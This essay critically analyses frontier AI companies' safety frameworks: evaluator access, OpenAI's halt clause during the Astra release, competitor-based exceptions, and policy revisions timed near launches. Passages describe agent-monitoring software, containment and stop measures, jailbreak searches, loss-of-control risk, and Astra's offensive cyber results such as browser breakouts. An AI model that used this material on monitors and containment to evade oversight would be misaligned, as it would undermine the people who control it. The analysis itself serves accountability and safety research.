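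When review takes place, the terms are fairly strong. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. But the chief executive approves the report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic sends it to the reviewers within a week of that, asking for comments within 30 days. A reviewer could therefore find a serious mistake five weeks after the company had acted on the report, and the policy would not oblige Anthropic to change its decision.

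### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic went beyond these requirements. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

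This was a real change from the spring, when METR reviewed the survey and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not, and it made no redactions. METR had already obtained better terms for a separate pilot study of several companies, under which the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report. Even so, METR warned in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

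Greater access could have fixed some of the problems with the Opus 4.6 survey. An evaluator inside the company might have seen the questions before staff answered them, and could have asked to read the follow-up conversations in full. Objections at that stage could have changed the evidence before the release. METR published its review about three months after the release.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The scope matters most for thresholds, because an assessor whose agreement covered only the monitoring of agents might have no access to the Safety Advisory Group's reasons for rating a model High instead of Critical. A delay could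 also matter if it kept a disagreement about that rating private until after the launch.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and version 2 of OpenAI's, each company's executives still make the final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and outside evaluators have no vote. The comparison with bank examiners is weakest here, because examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to act, while METR can only publish its findings.

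Publication could still have legal consequences. A company that misstated a catastrophic risk would struggle to claim good faith under California's SB 53 if an evaluator working in its offices had already told it that the model was over the threshold.

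## Checking what the company must do once a threshold is crossed

A framework should require the company to do something once it accepts that a model has crossed a threshold. For each duty, a hostile reader asks what the company would have to show if someone accused it of failing. For some duties, a well-written document would be enough to show compliance.

### Results, measures, plans and reports

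A framework can require a company to achieve a result, take a named measure, make a plan or publish a report.

| Duty | Example | How to meet it on paper | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve a result | OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Decide that the remaining risk is small enough | An internal assessment that contradicts the decision |
| Take a named measure | Anthropic will keep its bioweapons filters at least as robust as its first ones | Keep the filters but leave some traffic outside them | A log of unfiltered traffic |
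| Make a plan | OpenAI must specify safeguards for a Critical model before developing it further | Write the specification and build nothing | No specification with an early enough date |
| Publish a report | Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Describe the danger accurately and carry on | A missed date or a serious omission |

Named measures are the easiest to check, but they can become outdated. A company can also redefine them, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its security standard in May 2025. A required result doesn't become outdated, but somebody has to judge whether the company has achieved it. Plans and reports are simple to verify, but a company can complete both without making the model safer.

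### "Sufficiently minimize" and "strong argument"

OpenAI attaches specific steps to the phrase "sufficiently minimize". For each way a model could cause severe harm, the company must choose safeguards, decide how to measure them, and set an "efficacy threshold", or pass mark, for each one. It must then describe the safeguards and the remaining risk in an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI published Astra's score for refusing dangerous requests but not the pass mark, which it would have set if it followed these steps.

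The chief executive could also satisfy the duty on paper, because the power to make final decisions includes "accepting any residual risks". If the advisers reported that the safeguards were mediocre, the chief executive could still accept the remaining risk and call it sufficiently minimised.

The phrase also doesn't distinguish a dangerous model from an extremely dangerous one. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that it would suit any dangerous level of capability. OpenAI uses the same words for High and Critical models. The only difference is that they apply before deployment for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

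For each threshold in its policy, Anthropic writes that a developer "should make a strong argument" that the danger is under control. For known biological and chemical weapons, the argument must show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Earlier versions listed specific controls for each level of danger, which Anthropic came to consider "overly rigid" for future models.

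A company can adapt an argument to new evidence more easily than a fixed list, but it could satisfy a requirement for a strong argument with good writing. The company also judges the strength of its own argument. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge the arguments.

The standard binds Anthropic less than it appears to, because it is part of a set of recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Apart from some promises that depend on competitors, Anthropic only has to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes it is meeting the standard. It could write that it isn't, explain why the benefits justify continuing, and still comply with its policy. Few companies would publish such an admission, which would be useful to outsiders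 but would not protect anyone from the model.

### Keeping a safeguard or reporting its absence

When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises to keep its future practices in line with the description "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Because of the "or", Anthropic can drop a safeguard and still comply if it reports the change.

Suppose a Risk Report published in March describes software that reviews every action by AI agents inside the company. In April, the software can't keep up, so the company turns it off for half the agents. It discloses this in its next Risk Report, in September. The company has complied, but for five months anyone who relied on the March report wrongly believed that the software was reviewing all the agents.

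Anthropic adds that it "should make a strong attempt" to prevent ongoing changes from significantly increasing the risk. This leaves out temporary changes, and Anthropic doesn't specify when a change stops being temporary. But another passage requires each report to cover noteworthy deviations from the previous report, "including temporarily", and what they meant for the overall risk. A company could therefore let a safeguard lapse for a while without having to limit the extra risk, but it would have to report the lapse.

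Outsiders would probably never have learned of the contractor chats that ran without bioweapons filters if Anthropic had not disclosed them. But under this clause, failing to filter the chats would not have been a breach as long as Anthropic reported it.

Some flexibility is sensible, because if Anthropic had to preserve every practice it described, it could not replace a poor monitor with a better one. That is a good reason to let the company improve a safeguard, but a weaker reason to let a safeguard lapse.

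### Goals that are "not hard commitments"

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for the company's work on security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its progress openly.

This weakens some promises that look firm elsewhere in the policy. In a table of its plans for models that can automate AI research, Anthropic writes that it "will" achieve an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. But a footnote says that this column only summarises commitments from other sections and related documents. No other section of the policy mentions the logs, so the promise presumably comes from the Roadmap, where it would be a goal and not the binding commitment that "will" suggests.

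Anthropic sets public goals in the hope that they will act as a "forcing function", pushing the company to give safety work enough people and money. Such work often requires several teams to cooperate and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, and a company that treated every goal as binding might set only easy ones. Anthropic cites its earlier policy as evidence that this approach works. But that policy contained firm requirements, including a promise to pause, so its success is weak evidence that goals alone will have the same effect.

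Anthropic would breach its commitments by hiding a missed Roadmap goal, though not by missing one. Outsiders can hold it to its duties to publish a redacted Roadmap, keep old versions available and report whether it achieved each goal. Its Risk Reports must also cover changes to the Roadmap and any goals it missed.

Objecting is harder when Anthropic lowers its goals. The company says it will "strive to avoid" doing so "simply because we are unable to achieve them", so it could defend a change by giving any additional reason, such as new research. A reader could still compare versions of the goals and count how often one became easier shortly before its deadline.

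### OpenAI's halt clause

Anthropic no longer promises unconditionally to stop at any threshold, but on a first reading OpenAI still does. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

The word "specified" weakens the requirement because OpenAI could end the halt by finishing a document, before anyone has built, installed or tested the safeguards. For biology and AI self-improvement, OpenAI has to specify "safeguards and security controls". The cybersecurity clause adds the word "standards", which could mean that OpenAI only has to specify what the controls should achieve. The addition is probably careless editing, but it matters because cybersecurity was the first area in which a model reached Critical.

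Two other passages strengthen the duty. One requires a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks during development, so a document alone isn't enough. The other requires additional safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, so the company can't wait for a formal rating before acting. But neither passage requires a halt, and OpenAI decides which safeguards are sufficient.

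OpenAI also did not define the Critical standard. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards and lists required security practices only for High models. So when Astra approached the Critical threshold, OpenAI had to write the standard and then decide whether it had met it.

### What OpenAI paused and what continued

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Restricted risky research work after the Hugging Face break-in |
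| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week training pause, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and promised to revise its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release |
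| 3 September | Released Astra |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked the pause to OpenAI's commitment to stop at the Critical threshold, but the dates don't fit this well. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused certain training "for two weeks after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident". It gave no start date, but if the pause began on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the break-in, it would have ended on 4 August, three days before the announcement about Astra. The pause also covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release.

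The clause requires OpenAI to halt further development. In response to the finding about Astra, OpenAI on 7 August paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new controls and let the rest continue. It said it was taking these steps so that "further development of this model happens safely and securely".

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. The clause is stricter than that in requiring OpenAI to halt development, but more lenient in letting it resume once the safeguards are written down, even if they haven't been implemented.

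OpenAI said that by 18 August some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements, while a significant number of projects remained paused. The company prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the secure environments, and it continued smaller training runs while the largest was on hold. The runs it held back longest were for future versions of Astra, and the clause doesn't specify whether "further development" includes a model's successors.

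The slowdown was still substantial. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI also did not use the available evidence to argue for a lower rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one test Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser. Experts then found that the tested copy lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Astra also found a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. But the security company Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. A company looking for an excuse to keep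 Astra at High could have cited that result.

### Looking for the Critical standard

OpenAI's closest thing to a published Critical standard is a short passage in its 1 September announcement. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. If the model takes harmful actions on its own, the safeguards must "rapidly detect and contain" them. OpenAI did not quantify "robustly" or "rapidly".

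In the system card two days later, OpenAI named three catastrophes it was trying to prevent: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into financial systems that costs billions of dollars. The card also contains a public summary of the Safeguards Report. OpenAI's advisers used the full report to make their recommendation, and its leadership used it to decide that the safeguards were sufficient.

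The evidence that Astra met this standard is mixed. Four outside companies looked for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to help despite its safeguards, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and the company says it added protections against them.

The system for catching harmful actions by the model has clearer limits. It runs while the model is working, so harm can occur before it intervenes, as OpenAI warns. For some requests from software developers, it can send an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation. The standard is too loose to settle whether this system meets it. A critic could reasonably say an alert doesn't "contain" anything, and OpenAI could reply that it also relies on the model's training and other protections.

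Another test shows why specifying security controls is not enough. OpenAI gave Astra 22 targets based on the kinds of software in OpenAI's internal systems. Astra broke 10 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI says it has further layers of containment behind this software. That is a good answer if those layers work, but the only way to find out is to build and test them.

### The framework that OpenAI had not yet rewritten

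On 18 August, OpenAI was still working on the update it had expected to make before any model reached Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The Next Web reported that outside organisations would be involved. It also reported that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

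OpenAI had not published the rewrite when it released Astra on 3 September. Two days earlier, when it rated Astra Critical, its link to the Preparedness Framework still led to the announcement of the April 2025 version.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from research to public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without internet access and automatically stops the work if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The report says OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

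These are specific measures, and an inspector could test the last one by timing it. But OpenAI published this account eleven weeks after it released Astra, and it doesn't appear to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework.

### Followed, stretched or replaced?

OpenAI can argue that it did more than the halt clause required. It acted when it could not rule out a Critical rating, although the halt applies only when a model reaches that level. It also made projects meet the new controls before they resumed, although the clause required only a written specification. Finally, it delayed a valuable product, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

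A critic would answer that OpenAI stretched "halt" to mean "continue under tighter security". Some Astra work continued after 7 August, and OpenAI restarted a large training run four days before it published even an outline of the safeguards that a Critical model needs. If the halt applied only from the formal rating on 1 September, as OpenAI could argue, then the first model to reach Critical never had to stop, because OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient in the same announcement as the rating.

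One could also say that OpenAI replaced the clause. From August, its working rule was that a project could continue if it met the new controls. This may well be a better rule, because a complete halt would also have stopped safety tests that required running Astra. But OpenAI announced the rule in blog posts and did not add it to the framework. The Safety Advisory Group has to review proposed changes to the framework, but the framework doesn't require it to review blog posts.

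On the public evidence, "stretched" is the fairest verdict. OpenAI had to specify both safeguards and security controls before continuing work on Astra. It had described many of the security controls by 18 August, but it didn't set out what Critical safeguards against misuse had to achieve until 1 September, after more than three weeks of continued work. It may have had a fuller internal standard from the start. If OpenAI published that standard and it was dated 7 August or earlier, the verdict would change to "followed", which would also mean that OpenAI could satisfy the halt clause without halting work.

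## Testing exceptions that depend on competitors

Several frameworks let a company use weaker safeguards if a competitor already offers an equally dangerous model with poor protection. The argument for this exception is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models already cause. If terrorists can already get help from one company's model, strict filters on a second company's model may not protect anyone.

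Other industries also measure marginal risk, but rarely against a competitor. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a rival had caused more deaths. But they find that at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks in October 2025 referred to competitors' models in this way, some only implicitly. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

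### The clauses side by side

| Company | What a competitor has done | What follows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that risk area | Four tests, including a public announcement |
| Anthropic | Fallen well behind, or adopted strong safety measures | Anthropic takes on stricter duties, which can include delay | "Clear" or "strong" evidence |
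| Google DeepMind | Released a similar model with weaker protection | Google DeepMind may treat the risk its own model adds as low | Its own assessment |
| Meta | Released a comparable model | Meta uses it as a reference point in assessing its own | Publication of the comparison |

OpenAI must meet four conditions before it uses its exception. It must "rigorously confirm" what the competitor has done. It must judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception a day after OpenAI published it.

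The requirement to confirm is hard to meet because OpenAI would need to know what a rival's model can do and how well the rival's safeguards work, and some of that information may be secret. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to measure even their own models, and that a rival's published results may be exaggerated or come from tests that can't be compared. If OpenAI overestimated the rival's model or underestimated its safeguards, the case for relaxing its own requirements would look stronger than it is.

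Someone at OpenAI looking for a loophole would probably avoid this exception and use a different passage. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, that passage lets it consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning competitors' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The exception's four conditions don't apply to that decision. The group could find mediocre safeguards sufficient because a competitor's were worse, and OpenAI could say that it had never adjusted its requirements. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may summarise or redact that reasoning.

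Google DeepMind considers competitors' models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, rather than in a separate exception. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it writes, the risk added by its own release "is likely low". For the security of model weights, it can be enough to "match or exceed" what others apply to similar models. Matching is a weaker standard than OpenAI's "more protective". Neither of Google DeepMind's passages requires an announcement.

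For models that speed up AI research, Google DeepMind allows this comparison when it decides how well to protect them from theft, but its list of considerations for deployment safeguards leaves out competitors' models. That omission is sensible, because a rival's badly behaved model doesn't make Google DeepMind's own model less likely to misbehave.

Meta's 2025 framework went further than any of these. According to Williams and colleagues, a model reached Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model might reach the threshold, since neither would be essential. Meta announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which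 two models can both do. The loophole would return if Meta took "substantially" to mean "more than other models already do". Meta still compares each model with a "reference class" of similar ones, but the framework's governance section does not give Meta the right to lower safeguards because a competitor's are weak.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause ended

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a narrow exception. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. It would do so only in consultation with government authorities.

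In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that the risk it added would be "small". If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

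Williams and Freund note that this exception was in a footnote. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many people remembered only the commitment and took it to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now has a few commitments that depend on competitors, listed in Appendix A, alongside its own plans and its non-binding recommendations for the industry.

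The gap between what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the industry can be large. One threshold in version 3.0 of its policy covers models that could help expert teams make biological weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. For such a model, Anthropic planned to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses. For the industry, it recommended the same kind of strong argument as for known weapons, but covering these expert teams, which it thought would probably require security good enough to stop state-backed attackers. Its earlier policy had required Anthropic itself to meet that level of security at higher thresholds.

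Anthropic also changed its default. As Williams and Freund explain, it used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could lower if competitors were careless. It now begins with weaker ones, which it will raise if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the weaker plan then stays in place, whereas the old policy would have kept the strict duty. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies.

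### Appendix A, scenario by scenario

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed |
| Competitors are careful | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed |
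| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence of a significant improvement that it could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's duty to delay when it is ahead starts only with "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, but it stops as soon as Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A worrying rumour about a rival's next model might therefore be enough to end a delay, even though starting one requires much stronger evidence.

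Anthropic has a duty to match its competitors only if "all" the leading ones can show that their models are safe. If four of five could and the fifth could not, Anthropic would have no duty to match the four. Both duties to delay also apply only to models that Anthropic calls highly capable, meaning those that have crossed its demanding threshold for automated research.

The third commitment works in the public's favour, because a competitor's good safeguard can raise Anthropic's standard. Williams and Freund welcomed it and urged other companies to copy it. But a company could avoid the duty by concluding that the safeguard would cost it more than it cost the competitor.

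Neither duty to delay applies when Anthropic has a very capable model and a careless competitor is close behind, which may be the most likely situation. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. The addition doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause, but it stops anyone at the company from reading the appendix as a complete list of reasons for pausing.

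Anthropic can also use competitors to justify a decision in its Risk Reports. If it determines that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must discuss four subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors';
- how the comparison affected its decision;
- the benefits of continuing;
- what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

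A company trying to avoid this discussion would describe the industry-wide risk as moderate. The new rule also weakens the duty on regulation, because Anthropic only has to report the steps it took, whereas the old footnote required it to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

### Collective action and the charge of a broken promise

Anthropic defends version 3.0 as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on every developer, so no company can achieve alone what all of them could achieve together. If Anthropic paused while others continued, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also argues that some safeguards may be beyond any single company. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged security against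 the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments had stopped making sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

The argument for these exceptions is strong if a careful company that paused would lose its position and delay the dangerous technology by only a few months. But any company can claim to be the careful one. If five companies all keep going because each distrusts the other four, together they create the race they say they fear.

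Anthropic also wrote that the situation it described "has not yet arisen", so it could have kept the promise and used the exception in the footnote if a careless competitor later made that necessary. Williams and Freund reasonably reply that, to use the exception, Anthropic would have had to argue that the risk it added was small, which would have tempted it to say so even when it wasn't true. They thought it better to drop a commitment openly than to keep one that the company would not follow in practice.

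Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They still saw a loss, because a pause would have been a costly and therefore believable signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. They doubt that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report would have the same effect if the company released the model anyway. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic as an excuse to weaken their own promises, without copying its Risk Reports.

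Anthropic amended the old policy and did not breach it, and the footnote had made its safety promise conditional since at least 2024. PC Gamer nevertheless described the change as Anthropic ditching its defining safety promise.

The more convincing charge is that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund write that many readers took it as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and wrote the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 primer, said the biggest change in the new policy was the move away from "implied" commitments to pause. Others say the original commitment was stronger than he suggests. Someone who had trusted Anthropic because of the promise could reasonably feel misled, even if they couldn't point to a written commitment that the company had broken.

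### When the floor falls to the least careful company

This example shows how a rule can fail if it only requires a company to stay "more protective" than a careless rival. Suppose four companies' models together receive 10,000 requests a year for serious help with a biological weapon. Three careful companies receive 3,000 each and block 99 percent of them. A careless company receives the other 1,000 and blocks 60 percent. In total, 490 requests succeed, 90 at the careful companies (9,000 × 0.01) and 400 at the careless one (1,000 × 0.40).

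The careful companies then weaken their safeguards until they block 61 percent. Each can truthfully say that it is still more protective than the careless company. But 3,510 requests now succeed at the three careful companies (9,000 × 0.39), which brings the total to 3,910, about eight times as many as before. If the careless company later blocks only 40 percent, the others can drop to 41 percent and still make the same claim.

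OpenAI's condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this. A company that wanted to relax its safeguards would argue that serious attackers already use the careless company's model. If all 10,000 requests went there, 4,000 would succeed, and the other companies' safeguards would make no difference. The dispute is therefore about how attackers behave, which no company can observe well.

Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold for the company's answer to be right: attackers know about the careless competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may use the best-known model, or the one already on their computer.

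In the same example, suppose that everyone blocked by a careful company tries again at the careless one, with the usual 40 percent chance of success. Before the careful companies weaken their safeguards, 4,054 requests succeed (490 + 8,910 × 0.40). Afterward, 6,106 do (3,910 + 5,490 × 0.40). The total rises by half because a second weakly protected model gives attackers two good chances instead of one.

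### Five small risks

Competitor comparisons can also fail when no company is especially careless. Suppose five companies each release a model with a 1 percent chance per year of escaping human control and causing a catastrophe, and each company calls its own risk small. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9 percent in one year (1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049) and about 39 percent over ten years (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395).

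The last of five companies to release its model can correctly say that it raised the yearly risk by only about one percentage point, from 3.9 to 4.9 percent. The other four could have said something similar. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic because the danger grows through steps that each look reasonable. A limit on their combined risk would expose the problem. If society would accept a yearly risk of 1 percent from all five companies together, each could add only about 0.2 percent.

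The argument from marginal risk is much weaker for loss of control than for misuse. An attacker who has one good source of help may not need another, so the misuse risks from two models can overlap. But a competitor's equally dangerous model does nothing to reduce the risk that a developer's own model escapes control. Two such models might even make each other more dangerous by sharing code or strategies. A reader should therefore check whether an exception is limited to misuse. OpenAI's exception covers every risk area in which the company sets thresholds, including AI self-improvement.

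### When an exception makes a promise more credible

Exceptions don't always weaken a promise, and governments have long put them into trade agreements. Under Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that has promised to keep its tariffs low may raise one temporarily if an unforeseen surge of imports causes or threatens serious injury to its own producers. It must give notice and consult the affected countries, which may be able to withdraw concessions of similar value. A 1994 agreement added a public investigation and a normal limit of four years, which a country can extend to eight.

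Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner explained why escape clauses can help in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). A government can't predict how much pressure it will face from its own industries. Without an escape clause, it may refuse to sign an agreement, or sign and then abandon it when that pressure is high. An escape clause lets the government stop complying for a while and then resume. But using the clause must carry a penalty, or the government will use it all the time.

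Suppose that a government would lose 2 units of political support by keeping a tariff promise in a normal year, 10 by keeping it in a bad year, and 8 by abandoning the whole agreement. If using the escape clause would lose it between 2 and 8 units, the clause works as intended: the government will keep its promise in normal years and use the clause only in bad ones. If using the clause would lose it only 1 unit, the government will use it every year. If using the clause would lose it 9, the government will abandon the agreement in a bad year, because it would lose less support that way.

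A reader can test an exception in a safety framework by asking whether the company loses anything by using it. Trade law suggests also asking whether outsiders can see the company using the exception and whether it expires.

| Exception | Cost of using it | Visible to outsiders? | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's right to lower its requirements | Possible damage to its reputation, and the work of proving the comparison | Yes, through a public acknowledgement | No date |
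| OpenAI's "baseline risk" consideration | None | Only if its published reasoning mentions it | No date, but each deployment needs its own assessment |
| Anthropic's old footnote | A significant investment in making the case for regulation | Yes | No date |
| Anthropic's use of marginal risk in Risk Reports | Approval by the board and the Trust if it plays a major role | Yes, apart from redactions | It needs a fresh justification in the next report |
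| The end of Anthropic's duty to delay when ahead | None | No specific announcement | The duty expires, not the exception |
| Google DeepMind's comparisons | None | No specific announcement | No date |
| Meta's reference class | No express exception to use | Yes, in its preparedness reports | Not applicable |

OpenAI's formal exception is visible because OpenAI must announce it, but its terms for expiry are weaker. If the careless competitor improved its safeguards, OpenAI would have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. If the competitor withdrew its model, however, the text would not require OpenAI to restore its old requirements. The "baseline risk" passage is worse because it offers much the same relief without an announcement, so a company in a hurry would have little reason to use the formal exception.

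It is also uncertain what penalty, if any, a company would face for using these exceptions. Competitors cannot punish OpenAI for lowering its safeguards the way trading partners can retaliate against a country that raises a tariff, and some competitors would welcome the precedent. Courts might penalise the company. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company that recognised a risk, added a safeguard and then weakened it to match a rival would struggle to claim later that the harm was unforeseeable.

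Unlike the unforeseen emergencies that Article XIX covers in trade, a careless competitor is easy to foresee and may never go away, so an exception that depends on one could stay in use for years. A company could reduce this danger by committing to let the exception lapse after a few months unless it publishes new evidence about the competitor, much as a country has to justify extending a tariff.

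Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to this, because the company must explain its reliance on marginal risk again every three to six months. But when a trade exception ends, the old tariff limit applies again. If Anthropic's board or the Trust rejected the marginal-risk argument, the company could not approve that Risk Report, but the policy doesn't specify stricter safeguards that would then apply.

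## Reading revisions made close to a release

If a company can't meet a commitment and no exception applies, it can still rewrite the commitment. Many revisions are sensible, because models and tests change too quickly for drafters to anticipate. But a company can also amend its framework to permit what it is about to do. A reader can look for signs of this by comparing versions of the framework, then checking their dates against those of the company's tests and releases.

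### Marking and dating the changes

The reader first collects every version of the policy and any companion documents that contain promises. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy but links a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for only five, so readers have to compare the large rewrites of October 2024 and February 2026 themselves. Some promises have moved from the policy to Anthropic's Roadmap. The Roadmap's archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, preserves the original wording and target date of each goal that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One goal was for Anthropic to become better at finding ways around its own filters than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

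The comparison has to include footnotes and definitions, where a few words can matter a great deal. In April 2026, AI progress could meet one part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research if the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration". By July, Anthropic required that the trend "seems likely to lead" to greater acceleration, which is harder to show.

The reader then classes each edit. A tightening edit forbids something the company could do before, a loosening edit permits something that would have been a breach, and a clarifying edit does neither. The company's own label isn't enough, so the reader should look for conduct that only one version allows. On its website, Anthropic described its April 2026 edits as clarifications that did not significantly change the policy, but in the policy's changelog it wrote that the revision involved "some substantive changes". Under one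 edit, AI had to double the pace of progress, and doubling researchers' productivity would not count. Suppose AI doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers while the pace of progress rose by half. The old wording arguably covered that case, as Anthropic acknowledged, and the new wording doesn't.

Finally, the reader compares the dates of the edits with the dates of test results and releases. Test results matter because a company often learns from them, weeks before the launch, that it will struggle to meet a requirement.

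### The insider footnote of May 2025

Anthropic used to group its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-3 security standard was supposed to make the company "highly protected" against most attempts to steal a model's weights. Anthropic listed the attackers it had to withstand, including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote about the employees, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

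| | Anthropic's version 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic's version 2.2, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promised controls | "to mitigate most insider risk" | "to mitigate basic insider risk" |
| Insiders out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Who counts as sophisticated | No definition | Anyone who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights" |

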